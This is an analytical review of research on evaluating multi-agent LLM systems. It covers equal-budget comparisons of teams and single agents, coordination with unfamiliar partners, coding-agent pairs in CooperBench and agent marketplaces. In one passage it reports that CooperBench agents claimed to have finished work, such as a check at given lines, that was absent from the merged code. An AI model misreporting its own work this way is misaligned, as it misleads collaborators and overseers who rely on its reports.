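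Single-agent evaluation only partly shares the problem that circular rankings create. Extra copies of a task can also distort a single agent's average, and Balduzzi and colleagues treat duplicate tasks and duplicate agents alike. But on a fixed set of tasks, testing another agent doesn't change the other agents' scores, whereas adding a copy of C separated the scores of A and B. Even an unlimited number of matches would only confirm that A, B and C beat each other in a circle.

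Evaluators already disagree about what counts as part of a harness, but boundaries between owners add a new practical obstacle because evaluators can't buy access to another company's agents. Adaptation is the clearest new problem. An opponent may change in response to the agents it faces, whereas a bug in SymPy stays the same however many agents have tried to fix it.

Some failures appear only when many agents interact. Reid and colleagues describe a market in which many shoppers' agents look for the lowest price. When one seller cuts its price slightly, all the agents switch to it at once, and the seller responds to the surge in demand by raising its price. The agents then move together to the next-cheapest seller, which does the same. Each agent follows its owner's instructions correctly, so testing one shopper's agent against a fixed list of prices would find nothing wrong. An evaluator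 would have to run many buyers and sellers together to see the cycle.

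## Experiments that compare one agent with several on equal budgets

A company that builds its own team of agents can ask whether the team does better than one agent working alone, which is a simpler question than how a whole market behaves. But a team usually makes more model calls than a single agent, so a higher score may come from the extra tokens rather than from teamwork.

In June 2025, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* described a lead agent that splits a research question among subagents, which search the web in parallel and report back. With Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 as the subagents, the system outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The multi-agent system found them by dividing up the work, while the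 single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed.

The team also used many more tokens than the single agent. According to Anthropic, a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If those averages held in the evaluation, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. Anthropic's engineers attribute most of the success of such teams to the number of tokens they can devote to a problem.

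They support this with an analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95%. The 80% is a correlation and comes from a different evaluation than the team's 90.2% advantage, so it doesn't show that tokens produced 80% of that advantage.

Using more tokens may also be part of how a team works. Each subagent has its own context window, while a single agent has only one, which held 200,000 tokens in this system. A single agent with four times the token budget might fill its window before it could use the whole budget. The extra tokens are a confound only to the extent that one agent could have used them just as well, and testing that requires running a single agent with the team's budget.

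### What an equal budget means

Two systems have equal budgets when they have the same limit on their total use of a stated resource. That total must include planning, passing messages and combining answers as well as the work itself. The choice of resource matters because a team and a single agent can use the same amount of one resource and very different amounts of another.

| Resource held equal | What the comparison shows | What it leaves out |
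|---|---|---|
| Thinking tokens, which the model writes while reasoning | Which system gets more from the same amount of reasoning | Instructions and messages that each agent has to read |
| All tokens | Which gets more from the same amount of text | Differences in price between models, and between reading and writing |
| Money | Which gives a customer more for the same price | Waiting time |
| Time | Which does more before a deadline | The extra computation of agents working in parallel |
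| Model calls | Which does more in the same number of steps | The length of each call |

Suppose each call adds 1,000 tokens to a conversation, and the model rereads the conversation every time. A single agent that makes 30 calls reads 0 + 1,000 + ... + 29,000 = 435,000 tokens. Three agents that make 10 calls each, without talking to one another, read 3 × 45,000 = 135,000. The calls are equal, but the single agent reads more than three times as much. It also takes about three times as long if the three agents work in parallel. (Agents that exchange messages lose some of this saving, because each message lengthens the conversation of whoever receives it.)

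Customers usually care about money and time. Anthropic reports that running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions, which could justify a larger bill. A researcher who wants to know whether collaboration between agents helps should compare one agent with several at equal total tokens or money, preferably at several budgets. The researcher should also let the single agent use its budget sensibly, for example by making several attempts and choosing the best.

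### One agent and four kinds of team on six benchmarks

Kim and colleagues set out to make this comparison in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested a single agent and the independent, centralized, decentralized and hybrid teams described at the start, usually with three working agents per team. They kept the tools and task prompts the same throughout. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Testing all five setups on four benchmarks with nine models and on two with eight gave 260 configurations.

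The table shows the single agent's average score over the models, and the relative change with the best and worst teams.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 34.9% | Centralized, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 31.8% | Decentralized, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 62.9% | Decentralized, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
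| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralized, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

The centralized team gained 28 percentage points on Finance Agent, and the independent team lost 40 percentage points on PlanCraft. The average relative change across all teams and benchmarks was −0.3%, but hardly any individual results were close to that average.

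Trajectories from the two extremes suggest why they differ. To craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and crafted the item. A centralized team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to craft the item, although looking up the recipe takes one step and every agent can see the inventory. A Finance Agent question about a merger divides more naturally. One agent can read regulatory news, another can read the company's filings, and a third can assess the effect on operations, and none of them has to wait for the others.

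On Finance Agent, the gain from using a centralized team was largest for the models that scored lowest alone. Google's models rose from an average of 28% alone to 74% in centralized teams, Anthropic's from 28% to 64%, and OpenAI's from 46.5% to 79%.

It is less clear whether the budgets were equal. Kim and colleagues report matching the maximum number of iterations and the total reasoning tokens, which averaged 4,800 per trial. But a single agent could take at most 10 steps, while a decentralized team could take 27 (three agents, three rounds, three steps each) and a centralized team 45, not counting the orchestrator. The actual use they measured also differed widely. The last column below is calculated from the success rates and the reported number of successes per 1,000 tokens.

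| Arrangement | Average success | Turns per task | Tokens compared with the single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 1.3 times |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 26.1 | 2.9 times |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 27.7 | 3.1 times |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 4.8 times |

Perhaps the matched budget covered only reasoning, and messages were extra. Either way, the teams seem to have had more turns, which makes their worst result, the loss on PlanCraft, stronger evidence against them. Their best result, the win on Finance Agent, becomes weaker evidence for them, because a single agent allowed 45 steps might also have read more filings. Extra turns can't fully explain that gain, since they helped so little on the other benchmarks, but they could explain much of it on a task where searching widely helps.

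The independent teams did poorly, but they didn't vote on an answer, so their results don't show that independent attempts followed by a vote would do badly.

### Do teams stop helping once one agent is good?

Kim and colleagues found that teams helped less when a single agent already did well, and put the turning point at a single-agent score of about 45%. The pattern is plausible because an agent that solves 80% of the tasks leaves at most 20 points to gain, while the overhead of coordination stays the same.

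The figure comes from a formula fitted to all the configurations. In it, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P,

where P is the single agent's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the average. The effect is zero at P = 0.040 / 0.236 = 0.17. Kim and colleagues convert this to 45%, although the average single-agent score was 46.6%, so 0.17 standard deviations above it should come out slightly higher. The larger problem is that the 0.040 is itself very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if the 0.236 were exact, the turning point could lie anywhere from 0.3 standard deviations below the average to 0.7 above it.

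The 0.236 is uncertain too. The 260 configurations come from only six benchmarks, and results on the same benchmark tend to be similar. Allowing for this raises the p-value for the 0.236 from 0.004 to 0.105, which is no longer statistically significant. The single agent's score on its own is still a significant predictor, and Kim and colleagues treat that as support for the turning point. But its coefficient is positive, which mainly means that teams also do better on tasks where a single agent scores well.

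The 45% rule was also tested on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, where it was right for 15 of 16 pairs of model and benchmark (94%). The published scores reproduce this result if the single agent is compared with the best of the four teams. If the single agent is compared with the teams' average instead, the rule is right for 13 of the 16 pairs.

Each of these scores comes from 20 tasks, so its standard error is around 10 points, and the best of four such scores will often be high by luck. Luck in the single agent's score also favors the rule, because a lucky run can both lift the agent above 45% and make the teams look worse by comparison. Testing the single agent twice, once to classify the pair and once to compare it with the teams, would remove this second problem.

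Three newer models fit the general pattern that a team helps less when one agent already does well. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2 scored 45% alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. It is reasonable to expect this pattern, but a cutoff of 45% is too precise.

### How errors spread in each arrangement

In an independent team, a wrong answer from one agent goes into the combined output unchecked. In a centralized team, an orchestrator can catch it, and in a decentralized team, the other agents can challenge it. A hybrid team has both kinds of check, but agents can misunderstand each other in new ways because its rules are more complicated. Kim and colleagues measured how often several types of error occurred.

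| Type of error | Single agent | Independent | Decentralized | Centralized | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicting itself | 12.3–18.7% | 16.8% | 11.5% | 9.1% | – |
| Accumulated numerical error | 20.9–24.1% | 23.2% | 18.3% | 18.3% | 26.4% |
| Forgetting earlier information | 15.8–25.2% | 24.1% | 11.2% | 8.3% | – |
| Failure of coordination | – | 0% | 3.2% | 1.8% | 12.4% |

These rates are consistent with the explanation, since the arrangements with checks made fewer errors of the first three types, except for the hybrid team's numerical errors. But the centralized teams, which had the lowest error rates, succeeded no more often overall than a single agent.

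A better-known result from the same experiment is that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times, decentralized teams 7.8 times, hybrid teams 5.1 times and centralized teams 4.4 times. In a January 2026 post on Google Research's website, Kim and colleagues describe these figures as the rate at which one agent's mistake reaches the final result. They can't mean that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, because the independent teams failed 63% of the time and the single agent 53%, or about 1.2 times as often.

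The later version of the paper separates the two quantities. It estimates the larger figures from the tokens in the trajectories and defines them as the extra work that coordination failures cause. Under that definition, 17.2 is a strange value for independent teams, which don't coordinate and had no coordination failures. The ratio of failure rates better reflects what a user would notice.

### How the conclusions changed between versions

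The first version of the study covered 180 configurations on four benchmarks. The later version added SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench.

| | 180 configurations | 260 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validated R² | 0.513 | 0.373 |
| How much a good single agent reduces the benefit of more agents | −0.408 | −0.236 |
| How much having many tools adds to the cost of coordination | −0.330 | −0.096 |

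R² measures how well a formula predicts results:

R² = 1 − Σ(actual − predicted)² / Σ(actual − average)².

R² is 1 if every prediction is exact and 0 if the formula does no better than always guessing the average. A formula with many terms can fit its own data well by chance, so researchers often use a cross-validated R². The paper splits the configurations into five groups and predicts each group's results with a formula fitted to the other four.

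With an R² of 0.513, the typical prediction error is 30% smaller than the error from guessing the average (1 − √0.487), and with an R² of 0.373 it is 21% smaller. The formula still helps with prediction, but much less than it appeared to in the first version. The two values aren't strictly comparable, because the added benchmarks changed how much variation there was to predict, and the R² varied considerably between the five groups (a standard deviation of 0.17). Replacing the general measure of model ability with each model's average score as a single agent raised the R² to 0.413.

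Measures of how the agents coordinate also add little to the formula's accuracy. A version that used only the model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding message counts, overlap between agents, error amplification and the other coordination measures raised this by 0.013.

Two other claims became weaker. The first version reported an R² of 0.89 for predicting scores on a benchmark that was not used to fit the formula, while the later one states that predicting scores across different kinds of task is difficult. Both versions report that the formula correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations. But it predicted that the hybrid team would be best for all three newer models on BrowseComp-Plus, and another arrangement did better in each case.

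In *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*), Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) call the turning point "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". That description is fair, because a developer could use the turning point to decide whether a team of agents is worth trying, but would then have to test one.

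### Multi-hop questions with equal thinking budgets

Kim and colleagues' tasks involve tools and an environment that responds. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, used neither and compared how well one agent and several reason. Answering a multi-hop question requires finding a chain of facts, such as a book's author, then the author's birthplace, then the mayor of that town.

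They begin with an argument from information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that agents in a team pass on. The messages are produced from C, so they can't contain more information about Y than C does:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M),

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. An ideal agent with access to C could write the same messages itself and then answer as the team would, so its lowest possible error rate is no higher than the team's.

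The argument is sound for an ideal agent, but real models overlook things in a long context. If a model uses C badly, a team that filters and organizes C may do better. The argument also assumes that the messages come only from C. A subagent that searches the web adds information the lead agent never had, which is why the theorem doesn't conflict with Anthropic's result.

Tran and Kiela compared a single agent with five kinds of team, using four models, two sets of questions, and budgets from 100 to 10,000 thinking tokens. In the sequential team, which is most like a single agent, a planner divides the question into steps and each worker passes its result to the next. In the debate team, two agents answer separately and criticize each other before a final step picks an answer. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

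| Thinking-token budget | 100 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 29.0 | 39.0 | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.7 | 42.6 |
| Sequential team | 36.4 | 37.6 | 37.9 | 38.9 | 38.6 | 38.7 |
| Debate team | 37.0 | 38.0 | 38.8 | 40.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

From 500 tokens upward, the single agent has the highest average, though debate's is almost as high. The teams' lead at 100 tokens is partly due to unequal token use. Gemini 2.5 Pro accounts for more than half of the sequential team's lead, and on one set of questions its sequential team's reported usage was 281 tokens, far over the limit, compared with 84 for the single agent.

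The single agent's lead over the sequential team is well supported. Of 1,175 questions that Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted with a 1,000-token budget, the single agent correctly answered 124 that the team missed, and the team correctly answered 72 that the single agent missed. The gap is 4.4 percentage points, with a paired standard error of 1.2. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and often drifted from the question. In 23 of the 124 cases, the right answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final reply.

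But the budgets were only upper limits, and the systems used different amounts of them. With a limit of 10,000 thinking tokens on the harder questions, the single agent running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B used 724 on average and the debate team used 2,506. Tran and Kiela acknowledge that they couldn't reliably match actual use, especially for Gemini, so they compared systems by the budget they requested. In one case, Google's interface reported 1,687 thinking tokens when the visible reasoning came to roughly 359.

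Their detailed results still allow a rough comparison of runs that used similar numbers of tokens. These are for the harder questions.

| Model | System | Limit | Tokens used | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Single agent | 1,000 | 519 | 40.7% |
| DeepSeek | Debate | 500 | 500 | 32.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single agent | 10,000 | 1,522 | 42.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Single agent with a prompt to think longer | 2,000 | 1,986 | 44.9% |
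| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 2,000 | 1,777 | 44.8% |

With DeepSeek, the single agent is far ahead. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate beats the ordinary single agent but ties with a single agent prompted to analyze the question before answering. A team can therefore look better because it makes a model think longer, which a few extra lines in the prompt can also do.

With larger budgets, debate scored higher than either single agent on these questions with Gemini 2.5 Pro. At a limit of 5,000, debate scored 47.0%, compared with 41.9% and 45.5% for the single agents. Debate also used about twice as many tokens as the longer-thinking agent. Tran and Kiela conclude that a single agent is always the best system or statistically level with it, except at the smallest budget. That conclusion depends partly on confidence intervals that look unreliable, since a few don't contain their own scores.

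Finally, they damaged the text given to Qwen3-30B to test whether teams help when an agent uses its context badly. With 30% of the tokens masked, the single agent scored 23.4% and the sequential team 22.1%. With 70% masked, the team led, 23.1% to 22.0%. Replacing tokens with random ones produced a clearer reversal, but deleting tokens or adding irrelevant sentences produced none at the highest level of damage. These results give the prediction some support, but a one-point advantage on badly corrupted questions is a weak reason to build a team.

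### The mix of tasks can decide the winner

Even when budgets are equal, the choice of how many tasks of each kind to include can decide which system has the higher average score. In Kim and colleagues' results, the centralized team scores 63.1% on Finance Agent and 28.2% on PlanCraft, while the single agent scores 34.9% and 56.8%. On a test with equal numbers of each task, they would tie at about 46%. If three-quarters of the tasks were financial, the team would win by 54% to 40%. If only a quarter were, the single agent would win by 51% to 37%.

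*Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 ASSETOPSBENCH Challenge* (Patel, Shyalika and colleagues, 2026) examines the problem in a competition on maintaining industrial equipment such as chillers. The underlying benchmark, AssetOpsBench, has 99 scenarios that call for one specialist agent and 42 that call for several. The two groups contain different tasks, so comparing their scores would not isolate the effect of using several agents.

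Token use also differed by type of task. Scenarios about work orders used about 244,000 tokens, while those about time series used only 35,000. Relative to the average, however, token use on the time-series tasks varied more with a competitor's strategy (a coefficient of variation of 1.68, compared with 0.76). Patel and colleagues conclude that a leaderboard with many time-series tasks would mostly measure sensitivity to prompts. Their evidence is indirect because it concerns token use rather than accuracy, but it shows that the same token budget can be more than enough for some tasks and barely enough for others.

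Competitors developed their systems on 11 public scenarios, and the organizers then scored them on 11 hidden ones involving other types of equipment. Every entry used the same model. In the part of the competition about carrying out plans, the public and hidden scores had a correlation of −0.13, and one entry solved 8 public scenarios but only 5 hidden ones. Public scores were therefore a poor basis for choosing a system. But with 13 entries, the true correlation could still be moderately positive, so Patel and colleagues' description of "no signal" is too strong.

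The winner also depended on how the organizers combined the scores. Patel and colleagues tried 80 combinations of weights, and the official winner came first in only 44% of them.

### Identical and varied teams

*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) found that adding identical agents to a team soon stopped helping, while two varied agents could match or beat 16 identical ones. The paper tested teams of 2 to 16 agents that either voted or debated, and it matched budgets by fixing the total number of agent calls. The varied agents had different personas (such as an expert mathematician), different models, or both.

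The design effect for correlated runs shows how this can happen. Suppose the results of identical agents have a correlation of 0.6 and those of varied agents 0.2. Then 16 identical agents are equivalent to 16 / (1 + 15 × 0.6) = 1.6 independent ones, and 2 varied agents are equivalent to 2 / (1 + 0.2) = 1.67. Adding more identical agents can never raise their equivalent number above 1 / 0.6, which is also 1.67.

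*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) proposes estimating this effective size from a small pilot before building a large team. The title refers to Ringelmann's finding that people pulling on a rope each pull less hard as the group grows. The paper's formula has two parameters, c and β. A β near zero means the team soon reaches a ceiling, and a positive β means further agents still add independent evidence. The method separately measures how much the agents' answers differ and how often they are right or wrong together. Both matter because three agents can give three different answers and all be wrong.

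A mixed team may also outscore a team of identical models simply because it contains a better model. A fair comparison is with a team made up entirely of the mixed team's strongest model. Kim and colleagues made that comparison on BrowseComp-Plus for 13 mixed teams, most of which combined a strong and a weak model from the same company. On average, centralized mixed teams scored 12.6 points lower than teams of the stronger model alone, and decentralized ones scored 2 points higher. Adding a weaker model for variety can therefore hurt a team more through its mistakes than it helps through its independence.

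## Experiments that change an agent's partners and opponents

Putting a weaker model into a team changes the partners of every other member. An evaluator can study this effect directly by keeping one agent's model, harness and instructions fixed, changing the agents it interacts with, and checking whether its score stays the same. Any change in the score must come from the other agents or from chance.

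An agent's partners can be copies of itself, agents its developer could test against in advance, or unfamiliar agents. Researchers call play between copies self-play, and play between separately developed agents cross-play. Self-play is the easiest to arrange because it needs only one agent, but it can greatly overstate how well that agent works with others.

A small game in Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, shows why. Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to name the animal. The pair gains 10 points if Bob is right and loses 10 if he is wrong. Alice can turn on a light for free, but the rules don't say what the light means. She can also spend 5 points to remove a wall, so that Bob sees the animal himself. (Either player can instead end the game for a point or less.)

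Two copies that both use the light to mean "cat" score 10 every time. If Alice's partner is a stranger who is equally likely to read the light as "cat" or "dog", the same signal earns 0 on average. Removing the wall earns 10 − 5 = 5 with any partner, so it is the better choice with a stranger.

Gemini 3 Pro consistently used the light to mean "cat" and did well when paired with itself. GPT-5.2, playing Bob, took the light to mean "dog", and in their reasoning both models described their own interpretation as the usual or natural one. When different models played together, they generally scored well below the 5 points guaranteed by the safe option. A more capable model is not reliably a better partner. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, chose the safe option, while the much larger Qwen3-Max-Thinking did not. The newer GPT-5.6 Sol removed the wall far less often than GPT-5.2.

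Copies can fail too. GPT-5.2 normally removed the wall in about 75% of games. When the prompt said that its partner was a copy of itself, the rate fell to about 5%, and it turned the light on no matter which animal it saw, which gave Bob no information. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) reports better results for copies, which scored above a game-theory baseline in most of its two-player games without communicating. They did best when both players needed to pick the same action, and some models did worse than the baseline when the players needed to pick different ones. That fits the light game, where Alice and Bob have different jobs and reasoning alike is not enough.

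Results with strangers also depend on the game. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints, *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini agent into teams of o4-mini agents. Teams of Grok alone averaged 14.9 points, teams of o4-mini alone averaged 11.3, and the mixed teams scored in between. A Hanabi hint is a true statement about someone's cards, so it helps even a partner with different habits, while the light means nothing without an agreement. But Hayler and colleagues found similar failures in a simplified Hanabi. The dispute is still open, and *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026) takes a more favorable view of coding agents.

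### Melting Pot and held-out partners

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) made testing agents with partners they have never met a standard method. The agents were small networks trained for particular games, not language models. Each test combines a substrate, meaning the game's map and rules, with a background population of agents that the tested agents never trained with. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that the substrate stays familiar so that the test isolates the effect of unfamiliar agents.

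The tests come in three modes:

- In resident mode, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them.
- In visitor mode, strangers are the majority, so the tested agents have to fit in with existing habits.
- In universalization mode, every player is a copy of one agent.

In an example from Leibo and colleagues, a company that makes self-driving cars doesn't know whether its cars will be rare or common on the road, so it needs the first two modes to test both cases. The third mode can show when agents depend on a division of labor. In a game about chemical reactions, one group of agents did well together, but copies of a single member did badly together, because each agent had learned a specialized role and relied on the others to fill the remaining roles.

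Good results in training often failed to carry over to play with strangers, meaning agents not seen in training. In two games, agents trained to maximize the group's reward did about as well among themselves as agents trained on their own reward, but when they played with strangers, their scores were closer to those of random play. They had only learned to cooperate, so uncooperative strangers could exploit them.

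A low score among unfamiliar agents may also mean that no agent could do well among them. Leibo and colleagues estimated the achievable score by training extra agents directly on each test. This estimate is imperfect, since the extra agents sometimes scored lower than the ones being tested, but few later studies of language-model agents include any such reference point.

### The Concordia contest

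Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) applied the same approach to language-model agents in a 2024 contest, described in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*. The contest used mixed-motive situations, in which the players' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. In these situations, friends choose a pub, merchants haggle over fruit, workers decide whether to strike, two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders, and contestants on a reality show play games such as the prisoner's dilemma.

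The 25 teams in the contest all used the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, and submitted only the harness, the software around it. They developed their agents on public scenarios, and the organizers then tested the agents on 14 hidden scenarios with new background players, in both resident and visitor mode. The average score was 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent.

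Several teams reported much higher scores on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, and Smith and colleagues suggest overfitting as a possible reason. The hidden scenarios changed the time, the place and the number of players as well as the partners, so the drop doesn't show how much the new partners mattered.

The final gives clearer evidence. The five entries with the highest Elo ratings on the hidden scenarios played one another and the baseline. The table shows how two of them, megamind and cgcal, rank under five methods. Copeland's method counts how many opponents an agent beats. Ranked pairs accepts the clearest victories first and skips any that would create a cycle. Maximal lotteries, like Nash averaging, find an unbeaten mix of agents. The last method ranks individual runs instead of averages.

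| Ranking method | Megamind, hidden scenarios | Megamind, final | Cgcal, hidden scenarios | Cgcal, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 1st | 6th | 4th | 1st |
| Copeland | 1st | 4th | 2nd (tied) | 1st |
| Maximal lotteries | 1st | 4th | 4th | 1st |
| Ranked pairs | 1st (tied) | 4th | 8th | 1st |
| Individual runs | 2nd (tied) | – | 13th | – |

Changing the opponents affected megamind's rank more than changing the ranking method did. It ranked first or second by every method on the hidden scenarios, but fourth or last in the final. cgcal, which won the final, ranked anywhere from 2nd to 13th on the hidden scenarios, depending on the method. If the organizers had chosen the five finalists by ranked pairs, cgcal would not have qualified.

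Smith and colleagues' claim that the same three agents came out on top under all the methods is true of the final but not of the hidden scenarios, where only megamind was in the top three every time. Some of the differences in ranking on the hidden scenarios are probably due to chance, because the five finalists' Elo ratings there lay between 1562 and 1588, and an agent with a 26-point lead is expected to win only 54% of the time.

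Besides the simulated partners, the test used one language model as a game master, which determined what happened after each action, and another to turn the outcomes into scores. Replacing any of these models could change a contestant's score, as with the simulated customer in tau-bench.

### Two coding agents with one feature each

*CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) compares the same work done by one agent and by a pair. Each of its 652 tasks asks for two new features in an open-source code library. In the solo condition, one agent builds both features. In the paired condition, each agent builds one feature in its own copy of the code, and the two can message each other at any time. The evaluators then merge the two patches and run the tests for both features. Expert programmers confirmed that the features are compatible, but the experts' separate solutions conflict in 77% of the tasks,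 so agents that ignore each other will often write conflicting patches.

| Model | Tasks solved by one agent | Tasks solved by two | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 45% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 61% |
| Qwen3-Coder | 141 | 87 | 38% |
| Qwen3-Instruct | 41 | 30 | 27% |
| All five | 1,039 | 558 | 46% |

The paper reports the drop as 30% in the abstract, around 50% for the leading models in the introduction, and 41% in an appendix, which averages over levels of difficulty. The counts give a relative drop of 46%, or about 15 percentage points. A smaller budget can't explain the drop, because each agent could take up to 100 actions, so a pair had twice the allowance of a single agent.

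Part of the drop may come from unequal information rather than poor coordination, since the single agent reads both feature descriptions and each member of a pair reads only one. *The Specification Gap* (2026) measured the two effects separately in a simpler task, writing Python classes, with two Claude models. Of a combined 31 points, coordination accounted for 15.7 to 19.8 and unequal information for 11.2 to 15.3, depending on which is counted first. Coordination was the larger part in either case, though not by much.

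Pairs of agents in CooperBench solved 17.1% of the tasks when they could exchange messages and 17.6% when they could not, although some models used as much as a fifth of their steps to communicate. Messages reduced merge conflicts, because the agents told each other which lines they would edit. But patches to different lines can still implement conflicting behavior. In one case, the agents divided up the file successfully but never discussed the values their code would use.

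The instructions may be partly responsible. Khatua and colleagues repeatedly told the agents to agree on exact line ranges and avoid merge conflicts, but said much less to them about agreeing on a design. They developed this prompt by correcting earlier failures and report that such changes to it made little difference, but they ran every version in a single harness.

To find out what went wrong, Khatua and colleagues read 50 failed runs and assigned each a main cause:

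- In 42%, an agent had clearly described its work, but its partner carried on as if that work did not exist.
- In 32%, an agent did not do what it had promised. One agent said it would add a check at lines 100 to 104 and later reported it as done, but the merged code did not contain it.
- In 26%, the communication itself broke down, for example when a direct question about which approach to use got no answer.

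With only 50 runs, these shares are uncertain by up to about 14 percentage points either way, so the order of the three causes could easily be different. Isolating the agents also made each problem worse, because neither agent could look at its partner's code and so had no way to check a promise.

A smaller test on 46 tasks increased the number of agents. Success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. If each added agent brings another feature, success must fall somewhat because more features have to work. An independent success rate of 83% per feature would roughly match the two-agent result and give 57% for three features and 47% for four. The actual results for three and four agents are well below those figures, which suggests that coordination also got harder.

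### Newer models and conflicting requests

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, November 2026) shows that the problem persists in newer models than those tested in CooperBench. The study uses 155 tasks in which two developers independently give requests to their own agents. In 70 complementary tasks, the two agents' code has to work together. In 85 contradictory tasks, the requests involve conflicting changes to the same code, although a single solution can satisfy both.

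| Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code | Complementary | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 86% | 62% |
| Two agents unaware of each other | 57% | 16% |

Six other combinations of harness and open model showed the same gap, so it isn't specific to Claude or to one harness. The fall to 16% is not very surprising, because Mediratta and colleagues kept only contradictory tasks in which merging two correct separate solutions fails, and agents working separately should nearly always fail these. It is more informative that telling an agent about its partner made no significant difference, and that letting the two communicate recovered only a small part of the loss. Agents usually raised the right topics but read messages too late, or agreed on a design and then did not follow it. Letting them take turns on the same code worked in around half of the cases, but with a hundred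 agents, each would have to wait for 99 others.

Neither benchmark tests agents with unfamiliar partners. CooperBench paired each model with a copy of itself, and Mediratta and colleagues report results for one combination of model and harness at a time. The drops therefore occurred between agents with the same habits. Pairing GPT-5 with Claude could make the results worse, or better if one is good at catching the other's mistakes. CooperBench's tasks would allow that experiment.

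### A market of buying and selling agents

In the coding tasks both agents want working software, but in a market the buyer wants a low price and the seller wants a high one. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, simulated such a market with agents acting for 100 customers and 300 businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. A customer's agent searches for businesses, exchanges messages with their agents, receives offers and pays for one.

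Customer i's utility from transaction j is

U_ij = V_i × F_ij − P_j,

where V_i is what the order is worth to the customer, P_j is the price, and F_ij is 1 if the transaction includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. V_i is twice the average price of the requested items. If a meal costs $20 on average, it is worth $40 to the customer, and buying it for $18 gives a utility of $22. If the restaurant lacks the parking that the customer requested, the utility is −$18. Consumer welfare is the sum over all completed transactions.

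Search conditions had a large effect on welfare. When the system gave each customer's agent the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the highest possible welfare. They did worse when they had to write their own search queries and look through pages of results. Increasing the number of results from 3 to 100 also reduced welfare, by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* blog post says that welfare with GPT-5 fell from 2,000 to 1,400, a 30% drop, but the chart in the same post ends near 1,100, which is consistent with the paper's 44%.

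Bansal and colleagues suspect that longer lists lead agents to contact unsuitable businesses, and that agents then accept one of the first offers to arrive. A separate test supports the second part of this explanation. When three offers arrived one after another, models that completed purchases took the first one 60% to 100% of the time. The paper describes this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for answering quickly, but in one market GPT-4.1 took the first offer 60% of the time and the third 13.3% of the time, a 4.5-fold difference. The published percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each may be based on only 15 choices, which is too few for a precise ratio. Taking the first offer harms the customer only if a later one is better, as can happen when a good business answers slowly.

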